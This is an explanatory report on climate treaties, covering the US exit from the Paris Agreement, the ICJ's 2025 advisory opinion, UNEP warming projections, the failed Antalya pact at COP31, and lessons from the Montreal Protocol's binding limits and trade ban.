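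By staying out of the climate talks, the United States mainly loses influence. By November 2026 it had missed two annual climate conferences in a row. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, quote the leader of a group of African negotiators as recalling that everyone used to listen when the Americans spoke. Nepal's finance minister told them that other countries retreat when the United States does. However, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought the talks were better off without the Trump administration, which had promoted coal at them during its first term. A government that does not want a climate agreement to succeed will not much mind losing influence over it.

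Leaving the UNFCCC will complicate a US return to the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to the agreement. Until 27 February 2027, a president could rejoin Paris by filing a document with the UN and waiting 30 days. After that date, the United States would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days. If a president took office on 20 January 2029 and filed that day, the United States would be back in the convention on 20 April and could be back in the Paris Agreement about a month later.

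This timetable assumes that the Senate's 1992 vote still authorises the president to rejoin the convention, which lawyers dispute. If it does not, a return would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the Paris negotiators had worked to avoid. The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 congressional elections do not change the country's status, because Congress cannot rejoin on its own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, as saying that those gains offered a chance to start preparing for a return.

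### The International Court of Justice's opinion

A group of law students from the Pacific islands first proposed asking the International Court of Justice what international law requires of governments on climate change, and the island state of Vanuatu led the campaign. The UN General Assembly put the question to the court in March 2023. The court replied on 23 July 2025 with only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in its history, according to the American Society of International Law. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

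The court rejected some governments' argument that the content of a pledge was entirely up to the country making it. The agreement says that each pledge "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the court read this as a requirement. It held that each pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, and that all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

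The court judges a government's conduct by the standard of due diligence, which requires the government to use all the means at its disposal to reach a goal. It called the standard "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat. The standard varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances, so Germany must do more than Mozambique. Due diligence requires a government to adopt laws and other measures that could reasonably achieve its pledge, and to try to enforce them, but it does not require a government to guarantee success.

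| What a country does | Breach, on the court's reading? | Can the Paris compliance committee act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submits no pledge | Yes | Yes |
| Submits a weaker pledge than its last | Yes | No |
| Promises far less than it could achieve | Yes | No |
| Makes a strong pledge and little effort to achieve it | Yes | No |
| Makes every reasonable effort and still misses its pledge | No | No |

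The court's test is hard to apply to a single country. Suppose ten countries need to cut ten tonnes of emissions between them but have pledged only six. The pledges together fail the test, but the opinion gives no formula for dividing the other four tonnes among the countries. Its list of relevant factors is also inconsistent. Rajamani notes that one passage counts both historical and current emissions, while a later passage on pledges mentions only historical ones. The difference matters a great deal for China, the largest current emitter, and the United States, the largest historical emitter.

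The court also found duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. Even outside the climate treaties, every country must act diligently to prevent serious harm to the climate and cooperate with others in good faith. Countries do not have to conclude a treaty, but they may not present their efforts as "entirely voluntary". A country outside the treaties may meet its duties by cooperating as if it were a member, but otherwise it has the "full burden" of showing that its policies comply. On this reading, the United States would still have some legal duties to limit its emissions after leaving the Paris Agreement and the UNFCCC.

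### Doubts about the court's reasoning

Rajamani was outside counsel for Vanuatu in the case and admires the opinion, so her criticisms carry extra weight. She doubts that "will" in Article 4.3 creates a duty. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", and the two other paragraphs that contain "will" use it to make predictions. She thinks negotiators chose "will" in Article 4.3 to express a strong expectation without creating an obligation. The last-minute dispute over "should" supports her view that governments chose these verbs with care.

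Rajamani also questions how the court made 1.5°C the treaty's main goal. Article 2 puts "well below 2°C" first and treats 1.5°C as a further effort. The court relied on conference decisions from 2021 and 2023 that emphasised the lower figure, treating them as an agreement about what the treaty means. But those decisions also reaffirmed the full range in Article 2. She thinks that there are good scientific reasons for preferring 1.5°C and that the court should have explained them.

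She finds the court's reasoning on the content of pledges stronger, because the court reads the treaty together with climate science and the general duty to prevent harm. Governments that joined the Paris Agreement because they could write their own pledges may still feel that the court has changed the terms they accepted.

### Why the opinion does not bind

An advisory opinion answers a question from a UN body and is not a judgment against any country, so it is not binding, although the treaties and customary rules it interprets are. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* describes the opinion as still having substantial legal, political and moral weight.

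One country would have to sue another to get a binding judgment. The court said that any member of the Paris Agreement can take action over another member's breach, even if it has suffered no particular harm itself. It also said that a court with jurisdiction could order a country to adopt an adequate pledge. Compensation would be harder to win, since the injured country would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its losses.

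But the ICJ can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction. The Paris Agreement lets members do so in advance, but hardly any have. China does not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s. Vanuatu therefore could not sue either of these countries, the two largest emitters, over climate policy without that country's consent.

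### What governments and courts have done with it

Climate negotiators have mostly ignored the opinion. The main decision of the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, did not mention it and repeated the full range from 1.5°C to well below 2°C. By March 2026, only small island states had referred to the opinion in their new pledges.

The General Assembly was more receptive, and on 20 May 2026 it voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the opinion. Vanuatu and several other countries had drafted the resolution. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the text, and predicts that the resolution will have no immediate practical effect. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are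 recommendations. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will encourage governments to act and serve as a reference point in future lawsuits.

The opinion has had its clearest effect in national courts, which can give orders to their own governments. Many climate lawsuits challenge a national target as too weak or a government's failure to carry it out. The environmental law group ClientEarth (2026) considers the opinion highly relevant to such cases because the targets often come from Paris pledges.

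On 28 January 2026, a day after the United States left the Paris Agreement, a court in The Hague ruled in favour of residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It found that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its climate policy did not make a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it cited the ICJ's opinion in choosing that limit. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had quoted the same opinion in a ruling that required authorities to consider the climate when licensing coal-fired power plants. A higher court overturned that ruling, and in March 2026 the case was still awaiting a decision on the merits.

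These rulings can make a Paris pledge, or the goal behind it, enforceable within one country. They work only where courts are independent and the government obeys them, and a Dutch court cannot order China or the United States to cut its emissions.

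## What the Paris pledges have achieved

Under the Paris Agreement, a country can pledge too little, fail to do what it pledged, or submit no pledge. Weak pledges have been the biggest problem. If every country met its pledge, the world would still warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, although the treaty's goal is well below 2°C. Current policies would lead to only slightly more warming, about 2.8°C. Projections at the time of the Paris conference were about a degree higher, but much of the improvement probably comes from cheaper clean technology and from national policies that governments might have adopted anyway.

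### How researchers project warming

The figures of 2.6°C and 2.8°C come from the Emissions Gap Report that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published on 21 October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints much of its summary. The calculation has four steps:

1. Researchers estimate each country's emissions in 2030 and 2035, first under the policies it already has and then on the assumption that it meets its pledge.
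2. They add up the countries and extend both totals to 2100, assuming that governments keep making a similar effort.
3. Climate models turn each path into a range of temperatures, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.
4. UNEP reports the temperature that the world has a 66% chance of staying below.

Current policies leave about a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8°C of warming and a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C, according to Jendrischik (2026) in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. Temperatures would also keep rising after 2100.

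The second step is the most speculative, since no government has a policy for 2080. The New York Times article *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes the projections as reflecting an America that keeps Trump's approach long after his term. The figures are better read as a measure of present effort than as a forecast.

*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, gives a second set of projections. These are central estimates, which the world is as likely to exceed as not, so they are not directly comparable with UNEP's. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, gives its most optimistic case.

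| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet long-term targets, such as net-zero emissions | 2.1°C | 1.9–2.1°C, depending on which targets count |

### Pledges against the temperature goal

UNEP concluded in 2026 that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C whatever governments now do. It therefore compares the pledges with a new benchmark, the lowest overshoot it still considers achievable. On this path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The new pledges fall well short of this path and of a less demanding one that would keep warming below 2°C.

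| | Cut from 2025 emissions by 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

Even to limit warming to 2°C, the pledges would deliver only about half of the cut needed by 2035. For the lowest overshoot, they would leave emissions 16 billion tonnes too high in that year, a gap equal to more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025.

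Measured against the benchmark UNEP used until 2025, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap under the new benchmark is not a sign of progress. The old benchmark assumed emissions would start to fall in about 2020. They did not, so UNEP replaced it with one that allows more warming.

The new path is also very demanding. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year for a decade. Harlan notes that they fell by about that much in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. Countries would then have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100, or about eight years of emissions of the gas at the present rate. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this.

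### Why news reports gave two different rises

News organisations disagreed about how much the outlook had worsened. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the 2.6°C figure about 0.1°C above the previous year's, while Harlan put it 0.3°C above a "comparable" estimate.

Both subtractions are correct, because UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave a range of 2.3–2.5°C. The top of the range assumed countries would carry out only their unconditional pledges, while the bottom also included pledges that depend on conditions, such as money from richer countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the lower figure when he presented the report, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). If the 2.6°C figure also includes conditional pledges, as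 the word "comparable" suggests, the like-for-like rise is 0.3°C.

Much of that rise does not reflect new decisions by governments. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Removing the American pledge accounts for about half of the rise, which would be roughly 0.15°C. Anne Olhoff, a lead author of the report, told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C, and Climate Action Tracker calculates that removing the country's pledge and its net-zero target adds 0.06–0.07°C. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a degree can account for much of the difference between these estimates.

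In 2025, UNEP lowered its projection of warming under the pledges by 0.3°C, but a third of that fall came from a change of method. UNEP also warned that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. A change of 0.1°C from one year to the next is therefore a poor measure of whether governments are trying harder.

### Policies against pledges

The difference between 2.8°C and 2.6°C could be small because governments are doing most of what they promised, or because they promised very little. According to Rogelj, many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends.

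Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes. The first expects its emissions to fall to 80 million under existing policies and pledges to keep them below 90 million. The second pledges to cut its emissions to 60 million but only reaches 70 million. The second country misses its pledge but still cuts more than the first, which beats its pledge without doing anything new. Russia's Kyoto target was likewise higher than the emissions it expected under existing policies.

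If a pledge would allow more emissions than a country's policies are likely to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the policy estimate in its projections for both policies and pledges. Otherwise, a government with a loose target would appear to be planning an increase in emissions. This correction makes the temperature estimate more realistic, but it also means that a weak pledge does not show up in the total.

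PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) reports that the G20 members, which produce about three quarters of the world's emissions, were collectively not on track to meet their 2030 pledges in the previous year's assessment. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. UNEP expects recent changes in American policy to add 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. Neither increase counts as a missed pledge, because the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

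### Late and missing pledges

The latest round of pledges, for 2035, was due on 10 February 2025, nine months before that year's climate conference, and most members missed the deadline.

| Date | Members with a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| End of September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| October 2026 | About two thirds of all countries |

China, India, the EU, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were among those that had still not filed their pledges in the autumn of 2025, according to National Herald's *UN warns progress too slow to avert worst climate impacts*. The number of pledges then rose quickly as the conference approached. Mongabay India (2025) reports that the 113 members with pledges by 9 November produced about 69% of the world's 2019 emissions. Part of the rise came from the EU's single pledge, which counts as 28 because it covers the EU and its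 27 member states.

Yarrow-Soden's *The climate action emissions evidence* reports that UNEP's own tally for September 2025 was 60 members with 63% of emissions. This included targets that governments had announced but not yet submitted to the UN, such as China's promise to cut its net emissions by 7–10% by 2035. The UN climate secretariat's count included a plan that Joe Biden's government had submitted, although nobody expected Donald Trump to carry it out, according to IntelliNews' *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*.

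About a third of countries had still not submitted a pledge twenty months after the deadline, and they faced no penalty. Their lateness probably matters less than the weakness of the pledges that were submitted. Climate Action Tracker considers the round closed, and it still projects 2.6°C of warming based on the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before most governments submitted their pledges. Almost none of the 40 governments it follows had strengthened their 2030 targets by late 2025.

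The procedure did improve the quality of the plans. The climate secretariat found that most of the new ones had better-defined targets, clearer timelines and broader supporting policies. This is roughly what one would expect from a treaty whose binding rules mostly cover procedure.

### The collapse of the Antalya pact

Governments could have responded to these figures at COP31, the annual climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia, the joint presidents, proposed an overall political decision called the Antalya pact. The EU, the United Kingdom and several countries highly vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The proposed pact contained no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or to increase climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and cope with warming.

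Many developing countries were more concerned about money, criticising the lack of progress on finance and the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation. Chatterjee and Kung, whose account favours the developing countries, blamed EU "brinkmanship" for the collapse.

Each side had a reasonable complaint, and the draft gave neither enough of what it wanted. A poor country has little reason to promise to give up coal without help paying for the alternative, and the EU has little reason to pay for an agreement that leaves out fossil fuels. In earlier talks, the consensus rule had mostly helped oil exporters and others that wanted a weaker text, but in Antalya the EU and its allies used it to block a text they considered too weak.

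The pact would not have set binding emission targets, so its collapse left each country's legal duties unchanged. The conference also failed to agree on guidance for what a pledge must contain, which may matter more because governments had already postponed that decision twice. Countries can still pledge cuts relative to a past year's emissions, cuts in emissions per unit of GDP, or cuts relative to their own forecasts. Researchers have to convert these pledges into tonnes before anyone can compare them.

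The meeting, the longest COP in history, did adopt many smaller decisions, including one on support for countries struck by climate disasters. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries endorsed a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. Such coalitions do not need consensus, but reluctant governments can stay out of them. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, expressed "deep disappointment" and saw room to reform the process. Less than two weeks later, the shipping talks in London also ended without a binding rule.

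### Experiments on pledge and review

Because nearly all governments joined the Paris Agreement at about the same time, researchers cannot easily use real governments to test whether review and public criticism work as the treaty's supporters hoped. They have turned instead to laboratory games and surveys.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the review process in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played in small groups for real money. They proposed a target for their group, announced how much they would each give to a common fund that benefited everyone, and then decided how much to actually give. As in the ten-country example, each player did best by letting the others pay. Only some groups had a review stage, in which players judged one another's choices.

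The prospect of review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it hardly raised their contributions. If governments behave like these players, pledge and review will produce more ambitious pledges but roughly the same emissions.

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied whether voters would punish a government for breaking its word. They ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans. They randomly varied what respondents read about how far the United States had kept its Paris commitments, and whether they read that other countries had criticised it over them. They compared support for compliance across the groups.

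Foreign criticism increased support for complying with the agreement. It worked better when the United States had partly kept its commitments than when it had done nothing, and a government could weaken the effect by defending its record. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans. Criticism therefore seems least useful against a government that has abandoned its pledge and whose voters are mostly Republicans, as was largely the case in the United States under Trump.

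For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked more than 800 people with experience of climate policy or negotiations which pledges they believed. Respondents thought the quality of a country's political institutions mattered most to the credibility of its pledge. They rated the EU's pledge as both ambitious and credible, and had much less confidence in the American one. The more ambitious pledges were often also the more credible, so governments that promised little were not necessarily more likely to deliver.

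These methods have different weaknesses. The game can isolate the effect of review because the groups were otherwise alike, but its players didn't answer to voters or a coal industry, and they lived with their choices only briefly. A government that breaks a pledge may lose a court case or an election, while a player risks only the disapproval of a few strangers. But the players were free to judge one another's pledges, which the Paris rules forbid reviewers to do. The laboratory result could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

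Public surveys record what people say they support, but many voters who want their government to comply will still choose candidates based on taxes or immigration. The experts' answers are also opinions, and probably rest partly on each country's reputation. But events have supported their doubts about the United States, which abandoned its pledge three years later.

The actual pledges only partly match the laboratory result. Pledges for 2030 and 2035 are only slightly more ambitious than current policies, whereas the gap should be large if review mainly inflated promises. Governments may be cautious about near-term numbers because reviewers, opposition parties and judges can soon check them. The long-term targets fit the experiment much better. They would limit warming to about 2°C, well below the level expected under current policies, and most of the politicians who set them will have left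 office before they fall due.

### Whether the treaty lowered the projections

The best argument for the Paris Agreement is that projected warming has fallen a great deal since governments adopted it. UNEP reported in 2025 that the projection under current policies had fallen from just under 4°C to just under 3°C. The projection based on pledges had fallen from 3–3.5°C to 2.3–2.5°C, though it has since risen to 2.6°C. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and in spurring renewable energy, policies and targets.

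Emissions have also grown more slowly. They rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year over the past decade. They appear to have fallen by 0.1 billion tonnes in 2025, but the estimate of total emissions has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes. The apparent fall came from land use, while emissions from burning fossil fuels rose.

The timing does not prove that the treaty was responsible. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than expected. Solar panels were already becoming much cheaper before the Paris conference, after Germany began to subsidise solar power heavily in 2000 and Chinese companies built factories to meet the demand. Once solar power costs less than coal power, a government has a reason to build it without a treaty. If forecasters in 2015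 were too pessimistic about these costs, part of the fall in projected warming comes from correcting their mistake and would have happened anyway.

UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but this does not show whether the pledges led to the policies. Supporters of the treaty can argue that governments adopted the policies to meet their pledges, while sceptics can argue that governments wrote their pledges to match policies they already wanted. The small difference between the two projections, 2.6°C and 2.8°C, fits the sceptics' account somewhat better, but the difference would also be small if governments had raised their pledges and then passed laws to meet them.

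The treaty could have helped in ways that are hard to measure. Under it, governments must set a new target every five years, and national parliaments and courts can use its temperature goal as a standard. The treaty may also have persuaded investors that demand for clean technology would last, which would have lowered costs further. In that case, technology and the treaty are not entirely separate explanations.

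The last few years are a better test of the pledges than the whole decade, because the rule that each pledge should go further than the last has had time to work. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling out reversals in others. This happened even though renewable energy kept growing at a record pace and countries submitted a full round of new pledges. The tracker projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, the same as from 2021 to 2024. Its projection dipped to 2.6°C in 2025, but it attributes both the dip and the return mainly to revised data and methods.

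The Paris Agreement probably contributed to the fall in projected warming, mainly in its first years, but nobody has shown how much. Cheaper technology and national policy probably contributed more. Governments have not yet promised cuts large enough to meet the agreement's goal.

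## The ozone treaty, where national bans were followed by binding limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It sets binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals for every country and bans trade with countries that stay out. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. As with climate change, some governments had already acted at home. Their rules helped, but negotiators also had advantages that climate negotiators lacked. The chemicals turned out to have cheap substitutes, and the United States stood to gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did.

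### The aerosol bans

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans.

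The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, so its ban mattered, but it did not persuade the European Community, which considered the science too speculative to justify the cost. Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, and its government listened to the country's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. Europe soon overtook the United States as the largest source of CFC emissions. By 1982 members of the American delegation were saying that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

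The ban affected what the United States wanted from a treaty. In 1983 the country began to support a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which would protect Americans at little extra cost. Britain opposed this because British industry would have to pay.

### From a convention without limits to scheduled cuts

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The climate convention of 1992 was similar. Two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded in an assessment that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses.

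Ronald Reagan's administration was divided over how to respond, but in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask him to seek an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually their virtual elimination. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, which helped to settle the argument within the administration. Ten years after the ozone vote, the Senate sent climate negotiators almost the opposite message in the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

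More than 60 countries met in Montreal that September. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the European Community a freeze. The countries agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 and to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years, then required them to halve it over the next ten. Senator Byrd later wanted a similar arrangement for climate change.

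### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, had disputed the early science. One of its executives told senators that the link to ozone loss was "purely speculative". But in 1986 the company supported an international freeze.

Sunstein, who draws on several histories of the treaty, finds the reasons for the change unclear. Some accounts stress progress on substitutes. Others say DuPont wanted to protect its reputation, because CFCs were not especially profitable and were becoming embarrassing to defend. A more cynical explanation is that American companies expected to beat their foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

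The timing is evidence against the claim that DuPont secretly had substitutes ready. The company had largely stopped its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it wanted a freeze, and it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after governments had agreed on the 50% cut and a NASA panel had confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. A company with a replacement ready to sell would have had reason to ask for a faster phase-out. More likely, DuPont thought it could develop substitutes if a treaty guaranteed a market for them.

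Domestic rules contributed to this in two ways. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol sales, so they had less to lose from a treaty than European producers did. They also faced possible further regulation at home. Congress had given the EPA power over ozone-depleting chemicals in 1977, and in 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the agency to make it use that power. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, they wanted their competitors to face them too. DuPont warned that production might otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

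Carbon regulation has similarly led shipowners to want a global rule to replace regional ones. But the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and a coal company has no such advantage in making solar panels.

### Later tightening and the Kigali Amendment

In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also set up a fund through which rich countries pay poorer ones' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of using a substitute to comply. The fund had received more than $2.5 billion by 2009. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India joined in 1992, after the fund was in place.

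The protocol is also easier to tighten than the climate treaties. Members can vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list if two-thirds agree, including majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times by 1998, eleven years after its adoption, while Kyoto took eleven years to begin its first commitment period.

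Compliance has been very good, though not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. CFC-11 emissions then fell. Overall, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have dropped by more than 95%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. However, many of the replacements for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but do warm the planet. Kyoto covered HFCs but did little to limit them. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) suggests phasing them out through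 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol or, better, a new protocol on the same model.

Governments adopted an amendment to the ozone treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It requires rich countries to cut their HFC use by 85% by 2036 and developing countries to cut theirs by 80–85% by the late 2040s. It could prevent 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the highest estimates.

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, including 21 Republicans in favor. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020, signed by Donald Trump, to cut HFCs by 85%, so ratification required few new cuts. American chemical companies had substitutes to sell and lobbied for both measures. The senators also voted 96 to 0 to tell the State Department to seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the treaty.

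HFCs account for only about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments have adopted a treaty that sets binding numerical limits on HFCs for both rich and poor countries, which they could not agree to do for carbon dioxide. A trade ban to enforce the limits is due to start in 2033.

### The ban on trade with non-members

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade ozone-depleting chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Negotiators had also planned to ban trade in goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts advised that customs officers could not identify such goods. Scott Barrett considers the trade ban countries' main incentive to join the treaty and comply with it.

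No world government can force countries to keep to a treaty, so a large treaty is hard to hold together without penalties. A treaty is self-enforcing if its members keep to it out of their own interest. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, where "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

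The ten-country example, in which a cut costs the country making it $50 and brings every country $10, shows the reasoning in simplified form. If six countries all cut, each gains $10. If one of them left, the other five would only break even and might as well stop, so the country that left would lose its $10. A treaty of six can therefore survive. With seven members, a country would get $60 from the other six's cuts if it left and only $20 if it stayed, so the treaty would not hold.

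Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, which costs each outsider $9 per member. A country still saves $40 by not cutting, which is more than the $36 loss that four members can impose but less than the $45 loss that five can impose.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Result for a country that joins | Result for a country that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$40 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | +$4 |
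| 5 | +$10 | +$5 |
| 9 | +$50 | +$9 |

Once five countries have joined, every other country does better by joining too. The penalty cuts what the tenth country gets by staying out from $90 to $9, which is less than the $50 it gets by joining. But if no other country has joined, staying out is still best. Economists call this a coordination game, because each country wants to do what most others are doing. In an interview with State of the Planet (2019), Barrett described the Montreal Protocol in these terms.

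The treaty therefore needed enough members at the start. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country risked having to cut alone. The fund then made joining affordable for developing countries, and each new member shrank the market open to non-members.

The example leaves out what members lose when they stop trading. If that loss were large, outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett thinks outsiders believed the threat because the ban also protected members from leakage. Without the ban, factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to members. He reports that members never had to impose it.

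Barrett also credits two simpler features of the protocol. It limits each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a country that imports all its CFCs must act too. Its limits are also permanent, whereas under Kyoto, Japan could meet its first target and then refuse a second.

### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, puts more weight on national self-interest than on the treaty's design. He compares estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States.

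| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | –$313 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | About $0 | $325 billion | –$325 billion |

The Montreal figures come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars and come from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the protocol to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100.

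On these numbers, the United States would have gained from making its cuts alone, so it had no reason to free ride on ozone. But it still needed a treaty in the long run. The EPA expected half of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the protocol.

The figures are much less precise than they look. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave distant benefits considerable weight. Sunstein acknowledges that doing the same for climate change would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting emissions. He also gives estimates of the ozone treaty's worldwide benefits, which total about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. The global estimate stops at 2060, which shows how much such estimates depend on the period economists choose.

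Sunstein answers that he is explaining what officials believed at the time, not endorsing the numbers. The conclusion for ozone also holds if the numbers were far off, because the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overstated them sixtyfold.

The estimate for Kyoto is easier to dispute, because it treats the protocol as a complete policy. Its supporters saw it as a first step towards limits for more countries, and the estimate leaves out the value of those later limits. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures it requires. He also distrusts cost-benefit analysis. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, pointed to how the damage is distributed. A cheaper global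 policy would lower the total cost, but would be much less likely to change which countries stand to benefit.

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied with its target, in some cases by buying permits, although Sunstein had expected most EU countries to miss theirs.

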